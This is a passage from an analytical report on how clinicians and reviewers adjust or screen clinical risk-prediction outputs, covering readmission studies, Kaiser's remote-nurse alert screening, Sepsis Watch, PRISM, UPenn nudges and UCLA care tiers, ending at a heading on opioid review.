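Freund, Gondan and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of physician referral and insurance claims data-based risk prediction*, compared doctors with a model in ten German primary care practices. Their study avoids one of the main problems with Dorr's because the planned care management didn't start until the end of 2010, so it could hardly affect that year's admissions.

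In autumn 2009, 14 doctors went through lists of their patients covered by one public insurer and chose people for the programme. Commercial software used insurance claims from 2007 and 2008 to predict each patient's chance of a hospital admission over the next 12 months, and flagged the 10% with the highest predicted risk. Both methods were limited to patients with at least one of a few chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, and excluded those with dementia or active cancer and those on dialysis. The doctors didn't see which patients the software had flagged until they had submitted their own choices.

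The doctors chose 233 patients and the software chose 311, but only 30 patients were on both lists. In 2010, 49% of the patients the software chose were admitted to hospital, compared with 28% of those the doctors chose and about 20% of everyone in the study.

Freund and colleagues nevertheless suggest that doctors can spot people who are in fairly good health now but will get worse, and that these patients may benefit most from care management. Between 2007 and 2010, the rate of admissions rose by 34% a year among patients whom only the doctors chose, and fell by 15% a year among those whom only the software chose.

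Regression to the mean could produce the falling trend by itself. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of going into hospital in any year. About 200 will go into hospital in 2008, and only about 40 of those 200 will do so in 2009, although nobody's health has changed. The German software chose people partly because they had been in hospital in 2007 or 2008, so their admissions were likely to fall afterwards.

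The figures for each year help to separate the two explanations. They show the share of each group with at least one admission.

| Year | Doctors only | Software only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 16% | 70% | 60% | 17% |
| 2008 | 22% | 66% | 53% | 16% |
| 2009 (selection in autumn) | 27% | 47% | 33% | 18% |
| 2010 | 26% | 49% | 43% | 19% |

The large fall in the rate among the software's patients came between 2008 and 2009, just after the period covered by its data, which is what regression to the mean would produce. Their rate hardly changed from 2009 to 2010, when the software's prediction was being tested.

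The rise among the doctors' patients also came before the doctors chose them. By autumn 2009, a doctor could see that a patient had been in hospital more often that year. If the doctors had foreseen that their patients' health would decline further, the rate should have risen in 2010, but it went from 27% to 26%. (These percentages count patients, while the trends Freund and colleagues report count admissions, so the two need not match exactly.) The doctors seem to have noticed patients who had already got worse, which is useful but easier than predicting who will. Slightly in their favour, the rate barely fell in 2010, whereas it should have dropped if they had simply picked people who happened to have had a bad 2009.

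The death rates better support the idea that the doctors' patients could still benefit. In 2010, 10% of the patients chosen only by the software died, compared with 2% of those chosen only by the doctors. A care manager can do less to prevent admissions in someone's last months of life. But the software's patients were older, with a median age of 78 compared with 70, and only four of the doctors' patients died. Freund and colleagues couldn't test who would benefit, because nobody in either group received care management during the study. Testing this would require a trial that offered the programme to a random half of each group.

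### Predictions at hospital discharge

Hospitals also have to choose which patients get extra help after discharge, and several studies have compared their staff with models that predict readmission within 30 days. These studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the predictor gave a higher risk to a patient who returned to hospital than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. *Preventing hospital readmissions* (Steventon and Billings, 2017), an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist, put the models' success rate at between 55% and 80%.

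Nazima Allaudeen, who led one of these studies, said in Today's Hospitalist's *Think you can predict readmissions* that doctors' judgement was statistically no different from flipping a coin. Her team asked staff at a San Francisco hospital to predict readmissions among older patients, and 52 of the 159 patients they followed came back within 30 days. Case managers had an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing. Interns did best among the staff, with 0.59, and a published risk tool scored 0.56. Case managers and nurses also expected more readmissions than there were. Because the sample was small, the margin of error on each AUC is about 0.1 either way, so the study shows that no group predicted readmissions well, but not that case managers were worse than doctors.

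Staff did somewhat better in *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions as well as the LACE index*, which covers 359 discharges from a general medicine service. The LACE index is a simple score based on the length of stay, how urgent the admission was, the patient's other illnesses and recent emergency visits. The index's AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.689 for senior doctors, 0.641 for junior doctors and 0.628 for nurses. Adding the index improved only the junior doctors' predictions.

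In *Predicting hospital readmission risk*, by contrast, primary care doctors scored lower than the LACE index. They read the discharge summaries for 217 hospital stays and predicted which patients would return. Their AUC was 0.57, compared with 0.65 for the index, although the margins of error overlap. The doctors identified 31% of the patients who returned and the index identified 42%, with almost the same specificity.

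Across these studies, staff and simple scores perform about equally poorly. Staff would have more trouble matching models that are better than the LACE index. Senior hospital doctors who had just looked after the patients did best. Knowing the patient well may make a difference, but the studies are too small and varied to establish this.

None of this tests adjudication directly. The researchers asked for a prediction for every patient, whereas a reviewer sees the model's score first and only has to spot its errors. A case manager who can't rank 159 patients by risk may still know that one of them is going home to an empty flat with no heating. But seeing the score first may also lead her to accept it without enough checking (automation bias).

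### When changing the list helps

If a programme has a fixed number of places, every patient whom a reviewer adds takes the place of someone else. The change helps to identify future admissions only if the people added have a higher admission rate than the people removed. When a reviewer replaces 100 patients, the number of future admissions on the list changes by:

100 × (admission rate of those added − admission rate of those removed)

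In the invented population of 10,000, the model flagged 500 patients, of whom 170 (34%) will go into hospital. Among the 9,500 unflagged patients, 830 (8.7%) will. The table shows what happens when a reviewer replaces 100 of the 500.

| How the reviewer chooses | Rate among 100 removed | Rate among 100 added | Future admissions on the list | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | – | – | 170 | 34% |
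| Removes and adds at random | 34% | 8.7% | 145 | 29% |
| Removes well, adds at random | 10% | 8.7% | 169 | 34% |
| Removes at random, adds well | 34% | 25% | 161 | 32% |
| Removes and adds well | 15% | 30% | 185 | 37% |

The list gets worse in the fourth row even though the reviewer finds unflagged patients with nearly three times the average risk for their group. She would have to find patients with about four times that average to break even if patients were removed at random. Low-risk patients on the list are easier to find, since two-thirds of the flagged patients won't go into hospital, but removing them doesn't improve the list unless their replacements are at higher risk.

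Swaps near the threshold are less dangerous than swaps between patients with these average risks, because the patients at the bottom of the list usually have a risk well below 34% and those just under the threshold have a risk well above 8.7%. Exchanging the 495th name for the 505th does little harm if the reviewer is wrong, and even modest knowledge of the two patients could make it worthwhile. Moving someone up from the bottom half of the population needs a much better reason, such as a new diagnosis that isn't in the data yet.

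A programme with spare places can add people without removing anyone. Adding 100 patients with a 25% risk would raise sensitivity from 17% to 19.5% and lower PPV from 34% to 32.5%, but care managers would have 600 patients to look after. If the list stays the same length, sensitivity, specificity and PPV rise or fall together. CMS's claim that clinical judgement adds both sensitivity and specificity therefore implies that, on average, teams add riskier patients than they remove.

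Real data on swapping patients on and off a high-risk list are scarce, but Clalit, an Israeli organisation that both insures patients and runs hospitals, provides an example in which one model replaced another. Its first model scored patients on admission, and a later version scored them again at discharge, using data from the whole hospital stay. In *Identifying patients at highest-risk*, the later version added 229 patients to the top 10%, of whom 37% returned to hospital, and dropped 218, of whom 31% returned. The paper emphasises the 85 readmitted patients whom the first model would have missed, but the later version also dropped about 68 whom the first had caught. Replacing more than a fifth of the list therefore caught only about 17 more readmitted patients, a few of them because the second list was slightly longer.

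In *The Effectiveness of Readmission Outcomes Assessments and Assimilation of Prediction Modeling Tools*, Flaks-Manov, Srulovici and colleagues collected Clalit staff's assessments of 373 patients, 24.4% of whom were readmitted within 30 days. Staff assessments differed from the model's risk scores for 34% of patients. Nurses judged 12% of patients to be at high risk despite a low score, and 33% of those patients were readmitted.

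That is encouraging, because patients with low scores should have a below-average readmission rate, and these patients' rate was above average. But 12% of 373 is about 45 people, of whom about 15 returned, so the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 48%. The test also needs the readmission rate for high-scoring patients whom the nurses judged to be at lower risk, which the published summary doesn't give. Exchanging the two groups would have improved the list if that rate was 20%, but made it worse if it was 40%.

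Nurses may have more to add than doctors at this stage. *Identification of patients at risk for 30-day readmission* (2021), an abstract on almost the same group of patients, used decision trees to summarise how each profession assessed risk. Both sets of trees reclassified 27% of high-scoring patients as lower risk. The nurses' trees reclassified 22% of lower-scoring patients as higher risk, compared with 9% for the doctors' trees. The abstract reports that combining the model with nurses' assessments gave more accurate predictions than combining it with doctors' assessments. Ward nurses probably hear more about who will be at home to help, which may explain the difference.

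### Reviewing for benefit

Steventon and Billings suggest that practitioners and models may also pick different people because practitioners consider impactability as well as risk. The Clalit staff seem to have done this. About one patient in six had a low or medium score, but staff would still refer them to a readmission prevention programme. Staff were more likely to refer patients who needed social services or special equipment at home.

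A reviewer who selects on benefit improves the list only if the people she adds have more preventable admissions than the people she removes. Suppose she replaces 100 patients like the very ill one in the earlier impactability example (60% risk, 5% of admissions preventable) with 100 like the patient who couldn't afford her medicines (30% risk, 30% preventable). Thirty fewer people on the list will be admitted, so its PPV falls. But the programme prevents nine admissions among the patients she added, compared with the three it would have prevented among those she removed. If a study scored her on predicting admissions, this change would lower her score.

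This defence of reviewers is fair but unproven. The studies assessed Dorr's practices, Freund's doctors and the hospital staff by what happened to patients, and none measured how much the chosen patients gained from extra help. Doctors may want to pick patients who will benefit without being able to do so, and at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the patients who enrolled were no sicker than randomly chosen patients with the same scores. Newer models have the same limitation. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a model for discharge nurses and case managers from a Taiwanese hospital's records. They caution that ranking patients by risk doesn't identify who will benefit from a particular intervention. The nurses in their study worked without the model, so the study can't show whether nurses would choose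 better with it.

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers improve the list by keeping the model's original tier, the reviewer's tier and the date of each change, then comparing the patients moved up with those moved down. Many don't keep enough data to do this. Dorr and colleagues lost three of their 12 practices because those practices hadn't stored dated scores in a usable form. North Carolina's Medicaid programme could get most of the data from an existing file exchange. NCDHHS, the state's health department, requires insurers to send certain practices a risk list every month, and the practices review it and return their own assessment of each patient. If the state keeps both versions, anyone with access to hospital records can check which was more accurate. To measure benefit as well, a programme with more suitable patients than places could choose at random among the patients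 on whom the model and the reviewer disagree.

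## Nurses who screen alerts before the treating team sees them

In some hospitals, a model scores every patient on the wards for risk of deterioration, and its alerts go first to a nurse outside the treating team, who checks the chart and decides whom to call. The job is similar to a care manager's review of a list, but the nurse must decide within hours, while a care manager usually has days.

The main example is the Advance Alert Monitor, which Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital operator, uses at its 21 hospitals in Northern California. Every hour, its model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports one new alert a day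 for every 35 patients and a sensitivity of 49%, which means the alerts miss about half of the patients who deteriorate.

### Why Kaiser added a remote nurse

*Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes Kaiser's first pilot, which began at two hospitals in 2013 and had no screening nurse. The software calculated scores every six hours and displayed them on dashboards visible to ward staff. A rapid response nurse, who answers emergencies across the hospital, looked at the scores, took fresh vital signs from any patient above the threshold and told the doctor. Because the alerts gave up to 12 hours' warning, they ranked third in priority, behind cardiac arrests and ordinary rapid response calls. Staff had to evaluate 10 to 12 patients to find one who would deteriorate, which they considered acceptable.

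Paperwork caused more trouble because the first form was a long checklist that annoyed doctors who already knew the patient. The team went through more than 30 versions before settling on a short note. The two hospitals ran the scores at different times of day because their doctors did rounds at different times.

When Kaiser expanded the programme to its other 19 hospitals, it took the scores off the ward dashboards and had remote nurses screen alerts before they reached the rapid response team (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, 2020). Escobar and colleagues say the aim was to minimise alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding when alerts are frequent. The remote nurses are experienced critical care nurses with at least a master's degree (Kaiser Permanente, *Nursing Annual 2017 new knowledge innovations and improvements*, 2018). They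 cover all 21 hospitals day and night and handle about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day.

### From alert to bedside

An alert now passes through three people before anyone changes the patient's treatment:

1. The remote nurse reads the patient's chart.
2. She phones the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital and passes on the alert and any important findings. The two nurses review the case together.
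3. The rapid response nurse carries out a structured assessment and contacts the patient's doctor.
4. The doctor can start rescue treatment, which may include a move to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
5. The rapid response nurse records her assessment and what she did, using a standard phrase.
6. The remote nurse checks the chart later to make sure that the evaluation took place.

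The rapid response nurse has three hours to act on an alert and record the action, according to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023). Citing an evaluation by Martinez and colleagues (2022), AHRQ says these nurses have consistently complied with the programme's process measures more than 90% of the time. This compliance rate doesn't measure whether the required steps helped.

Three hours is only a quarter of the 12-hour warning period, but the model predicts deterioration at any time in that period, and some patients will get worse in the first two hours. These patients depend on the hospital's ordinary emergency calls, all of which Dummett and colleagues kept in place during the pilot. A ward nurse who saw a patient struggling to breathe could call the team without waiting for a score.

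### What the remote nurse may dismiss

Published accounts differ on whether the remote nurse can stop an alert. Escobar et al. and Paulson et al. describe the nurse reviewing the chart and then calling, as if every alert led to a call. AHRQ says the nurse reviews the chart to decide whether to call, and calls if it confirms signs of deterioration. Kaiser Permanente says on its website that the nurse contacts the hospital team "if indicated".

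A remote nurse who must call about every alert can add information and check that colleagues follow through, but she cannot override the model. If she calls only when she agrees with the alert, she can override the model by dismissing an alert about a patient she has never seen. Escobar and colleagues do not report how many alerts ended without a call or what happened to those patients, so their study can't show whether such dismissals are safe.

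Some alerts add nothing to what the treating team already knows. In the doctoral thesis *Alert Driven Rescue*, Linnen (2018) reviewed the charts of Kaiser patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Alerts often came within hours of admission, when the first round of treatment was already under way. A remote nurse can see from the chart that a patient is getting antibiotics, but not whether they are working. A patient who reaches the alert threshold despite treatment may be in more danger than one who hasn't been treated yet, so it would be safer for the nurse to call the team and mention the antibiotics than not to call.

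The remote nurse doesn't see alerts for patients in intensive care or those who have chosen comfort care only, because the model doesn't score them. Once she calls the rapid response nurse, that nurse must assess the patient and speak to the doctor, so she has little discretion. The doctor has the most discretion and can decide that nothing needs to change.

### Deaths before and after

Kaiser started the programme at the 19 hospitals one by one between August 2016 and January 2019, and Escobar and colleagues used this staggered start to build a comparison group. They calculated past scores for patients at every hospital, including for the year before the first hospital started, and identified those who would have triggered an alert if the programme had been running. This gave them 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response and 28,462 in which staff received no alert.

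Within 30 days of the real or would-be alert, 15.8% of the first group died, compared with 20.4% of the second. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, hospital, trends over time and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Unadjusted death rates fell by 1 to 14 percentage points at all 19 hospitals, but the hospital with the largest drop had only 109 stays with an alert after the programme started.

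This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison because patients in both groups reached the same score, and some hospitals had started while others were still waiting. But Kaiser randomized the order of only the first three hospitals. The order of the other 16 depended on geography and on when implementation teams were free. Patients in the comparison group also tended to be treated earlier, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounted for improvements that would have happened anyway.

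Kaiser Permanente's website says the programme saved 520 lives a year over three and a half years, or about 1,800 in total. That total can't be the actual number of deaths avoided, because most hospitals hadn't started for much of that time. The adjusted difference in deaths was 3.8 percentage points, which over 15,487 stays is about 590 deaths. The figure of 520 comes from the study and makes more sense as an estimate of the yearly benefit with every hospital taking part, but even then it looks too high. The study's rate of 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients, applied to its roughly 153,000 eligible stays a year, gives about 460. Getting to 520 requires including patients admitted straight to intensive care, whom the programme did not cover at that point.

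### Separating the nurse from the rest of the programme

The study compared hospitals that had the whole programme with hospitals that had none of it. Besides the model and the remote nurse, the programme included staff training, new palliative care procedures and a rapid response nurse who was on duty at all times and had no patients of her own. AHRQ puts the staffing for that role at 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital, which covers all 168 hours of the week at 40 hours each. A hospital that hadn't had such a nurse before might well have seen fewer deaths after adding one, even without the model.

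One hospital started its response team 16 months before it added automatic alerts, which makes their effects easier to separate. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* reports that deaths on the hospital's surgical wards fell from 15.1 to 12.9 per 1,000 admissions after the team started. After the alerts were added, team activations nearly doubled, from 14.4 to 26.3 per 1,000 admissions, but mortality stayed about the same. These results suggest that having a team mattered more than how it received its alerts, although other changes in those years could have affected both results.

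Deaths have also fallen in a hospital where no nurse screened the alerts. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) studied two ward areas of a British hospital where software sent abnormal vital signs straight to the rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) before the system was introduced to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%) afterwards. However, Escobar and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues (2014) in which automatic alerts shortened hospital stays but made no difference to deaths or intensive care admissions. That trial was more rigorous than the Kaiser study, though much smaller.

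Kaiser's data are also consistent with other explanations. The programme was associated with 9% fewer intensive care admissions among patients who triggered alerts, but also with 6% fewer among patients who never triggered one, whom the remote nurses had no reason to review. The rapid response nurses may have helped these patients too, since part of their job was to check on patients who seemed at risk. Or care at these hospitals may have been improving more generally. Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in vital-sign checks and treatments that could explain the lower mortality and found none that were clinically significant. They say they can't rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture.

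Counting treatments doesn't show which response to an alert helps. In Linnen's thesis, patients with sepsis who died had received more than twice as much rapid intravenous fluid after the alert as those who survived. The fluid may not have helped, but doctors also give more of it to patients who are already doing badly.

*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of this kind in nursing and treats the model and its workflow as a single intervention. One of these studies, by Gallo and colleagues, compared patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups are nearly identical and in hospital at the same time, so the design mostly rules out general improvement over time as the cause of any difference in their outcomes. But it still tests the alert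 and the response together. To measure what a remote nurse adds, a hospital would have to keep the model and the rapid response team unchanged and send a random half of the alerts straight to the team.

### Alerts that go straight to the ward

At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, the CHARTwatch system sent alerts about high-risk patients directly to the doctors on the general medicine wards, without an outside nurse screening them first. The doctors then followed a set pathway. According to Kosmidis and colleagues, charge nurses (who run a ward's shift) and bedside nurses also used the risk information to decide how closely to monitor patients and which nurse should care for each one.

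In *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration*, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared 13,649 general medicine admissions from before and after the system started, and did the same for 8,470 admissions to specialist wards that had no alerts. Deaths among general medicine patients who were not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted reduction of 26% (95% confidence interval 0% to 45%). On the specialist wards they fell from 2.1% to 1.9%, an adjusted reduction of 11% that could easily be due to chance. The confidence intervals for the two reductions overlap so much that the study can't show that deaths fell further on the wards with alerts.

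Comparing Toronto's 26% reduction with Kaiser's 16% doesn't show whether screening nurses are worth having, because the hospitals, models, patients and definitions of death all differed. Toronto's estimate is also far less precise.

A workflow from Stanford also sends alerts directly to the treating team when a patient's risk of deterioration in the next 6 to 18 hours passes 20%. The patient's nurse and a second nurse first assess the patient and check whether the alert is valid. The patient's nurse then talks to the doctors, in person or by phone, using a script that covers the patient's high risk, the nurse's concerns, the likely reasons, and what the team will do. The first check is similar to the one Kaiser's remote nurse makes, but the Stanford nurses can see the patient and have to fit the check around their other work.

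A randomised trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues, which Kosmidis and colleagues also include, has the strongest-looking result for a direct call. The charge nurse got a phone call when a model detected possible sepsis in an intensive care patient. The death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower than with the hospital's existing detector. The trial had only 142 patients, so the true effect is probably much smaller.

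### Nurses who phone emergency doctors

Before Duke University Hospital introduced the Sepsis Watch model in its emergency department in 2018, it had tried alerting ward nurses directly with an automated early warning score. Bedoya and colleagues (2019) found that frontline nurses largely ignored the score and complained of too many alerts. For Sepsis Watch, the hospital instead asked its rapid response nurses to watch the dashboard. When a patient appeared to be at high risk of sepsis, the nurse read the chart and phoned the emergency doctor. If the doctor agreed to treat the patient for sepsis, the nurse tracked whether staff completed the treatment steps on time.

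At Kaiser, the remote nurse phones another nurse, who examines the patient before speaking to the doctor. At Duke, the nurse had to phone a doctor in another department about a patient she hadn't examined, but whom the doctor might have just seen. She was also prompting someone with more authority, based on a score she couldn't fully explain.

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied how staff coped with this. They found that the system worked partly because the nurses did a lot of work that nobody had planned for and that doesn't appear in a log of calls made or treatments completed. The nurses learned to gather enough from the chart to answer the doctor's questions, to judge when to call, and to word the call so that it didn't sound like a criticism. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", meaning the work of mending the disruptions that a new technology causes in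 an existing workplace.

A hospital that copies Duke's software and job description may therefore get worse results than Duke without understanding why. It can reduce the friction by agreeing with its emergency doctors beforehand on what a call commits them to, and by giving nurses time to read the chart first. Kaiser's extra step probably helps too, because the rapid response nurse can tell the doctor what she has just seen at the bedside.

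### Whether the extra step is worth it

At one alert a day per 35 patients, a bedside nurse with five patients would get one about every 14 twelve-hour shifts, or roughly once a month. A nurse who deals with alerts that rarely may not remember what to do, while the off-site nurses who screen them deal with dozens a day and check afterwards that somebody acted. Kaiser Permanente (2020) says that screening spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions, but this is a weaker argument for it because the alerts are so infrequent.

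Screening also adds a second point at which staff can miss a patient. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 100 patients who will deteriorate, close to the rate in Kaiser's pilot. A remote nurse dismisses half of the 900 false alarms and five of the 100 real ones. The hospital team gets 545 calls instead of 1,000, and PPV rises from 10% to 17%. If the team then fails to act on 5% of the real cases the nurse passes on, it misses about five more, for a total of about ten.

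Without the remote nurse, the treating team would get all 1,000 alerts. If staff still failed to act on only 5% of the 100 real ones, they would miss five patients, compared with 10 when the nurse screens. If they ignored 20% because there were so many alerts, they would miss 20. Screening is therefore most useful where staff already ignore many alerts, as they did at Duke, and hardest to justify where alerts are rare and staff take them seriously.

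The cost of screening each alert depends mostly on the size of the hospital or hospital system. Keeping one remote nurse on duty around the clock takes 4.2 full-time nurses, whether she covers one hospital or 21. A single hospital with Kaiser's alert rate would have about 760 alerts a year, or 180 for each of those nurses, which is less than one per working day. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals may be unable to afford this. A smaller hospital can have its rapid response nurse screen alerts, as Duke did, but alerts may have to wait while she handles an emergency.

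A central team could also review more alerts than the wards could tolerate. Kaiser could lower its 8% threshold to catch some of the deteriorating patients the model now misses, and have the remote nurses filter out the extra false alarms. The nurses would need permission to dismiss alerts, and Kaiser would need to record every dismissal and check what happened to the patient.

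## How strongly the workflow requires someone to act

If Ruth's score crosses the threshold while her doctor is away and the care manager is busy, in some programmes nothing happens and nobody notices. In others, someone phones her because everyone on the list gets a call, or a coordinator sees that a required review is missing. The table sorts these arrangements into five degrees of obligation, according to what happens if nobody responds to the score.

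| Degree of obligation | If nobody responds to the score | Closest programme |
|---|---|---|
| Score available | Nothing happens | PRISM in Welsh general practices |
| Prompt, then a free choice | Nothing happens, but a named clinician has had a reminder | Cancer clinics in Pennsylvania |
| Action by default | Staff go ahead unless a clinician declines | UCLA's primary care clinics |
| Mandatory, documented review | A required entry is missing from the record | Opioid and suicide-risk programmes for US veterans |
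| Automatic action | Software acts unless someone stops it | AI agents that phone patients |

How strongly the workflow requires action also changes what an override involves. If the score is only available to view, a doctor who disagrees with it can ignore it without leaving a record. If action is the default, she has to decline it. If review is mandatory, she has to open the chart and document her review, but she can still write that nothing needs to change.

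### Scores that practices could look up

PRISM is software that predicts each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues tested it in 32 general practices in South Wales with 230,099 patients (*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, 2018). They used a stepped wedge trial, in which every practice starts without the software and groups of practices switch to it in random order, so researchers can compare practices that have switched with those still waiting.

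Staff could see the PRISM scores on a secure website. They also had two hours of training, a handbook and two local GPs to advise them, but nobody specified how or when they should use the scores. During the trial, 58 staff registered and logged in a total of 260 times, or about eight times per practice. Logins understate how much practices used PRISM, because most practices printed lists of patients.

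After practices got PRISM, emergency admissions rose by about 1%, emergency department visits by 3% and outpatient visits by 5%. Costs to the National Health Service (NHS) rose by £76 per patient per year, although introducing PRISM cost only 11p per patient. Death rates did not change. Snooks and colleagues suggest that the scores, together with payments for focusing on high-risk patients, alerted GPs to unmet needs and made them more willing to send people to hospital.

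That may have happened, but some of the figures don't fit it well. The 80% of patients with the lowest scores account for about 60% of the extra cost, and practices had little reason to look them up. The 0.5% of patients with the highest scores averaged 3.30 emergency admissions a year with PRISM and 3.48 without it. The reported increase in this group appears only on a logarithmic scale, which gives a patient's first admission more weight than their tenth. Both results could be right if more patients went into hospital once and fewer went in many times. The trial is good evidence that PRISM did not reduce the use of health services overall, but weaker evidence that it increased emergency admissions.

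Physical health scores in a patient survey were slightly higher with PRISM, but this doesn't establish that patients felt better. Patients at highest risk of admission also scored better than those at lowest risk (45.6 compared with 34.4), the opposite of what would be expected, so something may be wrong with the scores.

The PRISM trial also can't isolate the effect of making scores available, because practices got the software and a duty to review patients together. At the time, NHS Wales was paying practices to identify the 0.5% of their patients at highest risk, review them and manage their care actively. Practices in the trial received this money throughout, but they only had to start the reviews once they had PRISM.

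The practices also had little new to offer the patients they found. The trial's protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model*, matched each risk level to a type of care, from prevention for the lowest to individual case management for the highest, but practices in the trial were free to plan their own response. The health service had intended to give practices more access to community teams from several professions, but never did.

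### What to do about a high score

Arakelyan and colleagues found a similar gap when they interviewed 30 health workers in Scotland in 2023 and 2024. The workers named unclear guidance on how to respond to a score as a barrier to using risk-scoring tools. One newly qualified GP wanted each list of 20 people at risk of admission to come with a package of effective interventions that staff already knew how to deliver.

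It was also unclear who should respond to the scores. A social worker expected GPs to do so in their ordinary assessments. A hospital geriatrician thought that GPs were best placed but might not agree, and that the job might belong to geriatricians or other doctors. GP practices in Scotland are independent contractors, so a health board has to negotiate with them over new work. If it only sends them the scores, each profession can reasonably assume that another is dealing with the patient.

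Patients and carers in the same study raised the question too. One woman asked whether professionals would discuss the risk with her and tell her what to do about it, and who would monitor her progress. A score without a plan could make a patient more worried without improving their care.

A programme can avoid much of this confusion by writing down, for each risk tier, who contacts the patient, how soon, and what that person can offer. If it can't say what that person can offer, it is probably too early to send out the scores.

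### A reminder on the morning of the appointment

In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested a workflow with a much more specific request. They wanted cancer clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania Health System to have more "serious illness conversations", structured talks about what a patient understands, fears and wants from treatment. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days.

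The workflow had three parts:

1. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email saying how many of these conversations they had held in the past four weeks and how they compared with their colleagues.
2. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week who had the highest predicted risk of death, as long as the risk was at least 10%.
3. On the morning of each listed patient's appointment, the clinician got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless she had ticked a box to decline it or someone had held one in the past two months.

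Clinicians received the text message reminder by default, but they were free to ignore it and not have the conversation.

The trial included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients, and clinics switched to the new workflow in random order. Clinicians documented conversations at 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients before the switch and 15.2% afterwards, which still left about 85% of these appointments without one. Some clinicians may have had good reasons, such as a patient who had just received bad news, but they were not asked to record them.

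Conversations with patients whom the model had not marked as high risk also increased, from 0.8% to 2.8% of appointments. Because there were so many of these patients, they accounted for just over half of all conversations under the new workflow. The list and the texts can't have prompted those conversations directly. Clinicians may have started routinely thinking about prognosis, or the new emails may have pushed them to hold more conversations with patients in general. Clinicians in the comparison group were already getting weekly emails about their performance, so being compared with colleagues is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

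Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks and found that the effect on conversations lasted. Conversations took place at 13.5% of high-risk appointments, compared with 3.4% without the workflow. Among patients who died, 7.5% had chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 10.4% without the workflow. Deaths in hospital, intensive care stays and hospice use did not change.

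The reduction in late chemotherapy is plausible, because a patient who talks about her priorities may choose to stop treatment. But only 24 patients in the comparison group had late chemotherapy, and the size of the effect depends heavily on statistical adjustment. The raw figures imply about 30% lower odds, and the adjusted figures imply 75%. The researchers also didn't measure whether patients felt better informed or less distressed, which is a large part of the reason for having the conversation.

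### Contact as the default

At UCLA Health in Los Angeles, a high score put a patient on the list of a particular staff member, who aimed to contact everyone on it at least once every three months. *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024) reports a stepped wedge trial of this arrangement in 48 primary care clinics. Nobody had to approve the contact first, so outreach was in effect the default. The paper doesn't describe a formal way for a doctor to decline outreach for a patient.

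The model picked out patients with more than a 35% chance of an emergency visit or hospital admission in the next 12 months. UCLA divided them into three tiers and gave each tier to different staff:

| Tier | Who was in it | Who contacted them | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | Top 5% of the at-risk group | Nurse or clinical social worker | Review the chart, find out what keeps the patient from following the care plan, watch for worrying symptoms, address depression |
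| High risk | At least one admission or two emergency visits in the past year | Administrative care coordinator | Follow up the doctor's plan, arrange transport and prescriptions, pass complex cases to a nurse or social worker |
| Rising risk | No admissions and at most one emergency visit in the past year | Clinic's administrative staff | Rebook missed appointments, chase referrals and tests |

This answers the question the Scottish GPs raised. A care coordinator who found a patient's name on her list knew she had to call them, what to ask, and who could take over if the problem was medical.

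The main analysis covered 3,007 patients in the two upper tiers. Potentially preventable admissions fell by 27% (95% confidence interval 6% to 44%) when clinics started the programme. The study used a broad definition of potentially preventable, counting any admission unrelated to injury or childbirth. Total admissions fell by 19% and total emergency visits by 15%, but either result could be due to chance, although the paper's discussion calls both reductions significant.

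The trial's result is also less reliable than one might expect from 48 clinics. UCLA switched the clinics over in only four groups, so an unusual year in one group could have affected the result. The third group started in January 2020, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic kept many people away from hospitals. Comparison clinics in the same city went through the pandemic too, which reduces this problem, but its effects may have differed between neighbourhoods.

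More intensive support did not clearly produce larger reductions in admissions. Total admissions fell by 23% among high-risk patients, who had support from administrators, and by only 5% among the highest-risk patients, who had a nurse or social worker. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and preventable admissions fell more in the highest tier, so these results don't show that administrators did better. But much of the benefit may have come from simple tasks such as rebooking appointments.

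### Mandatory review of opioid patients

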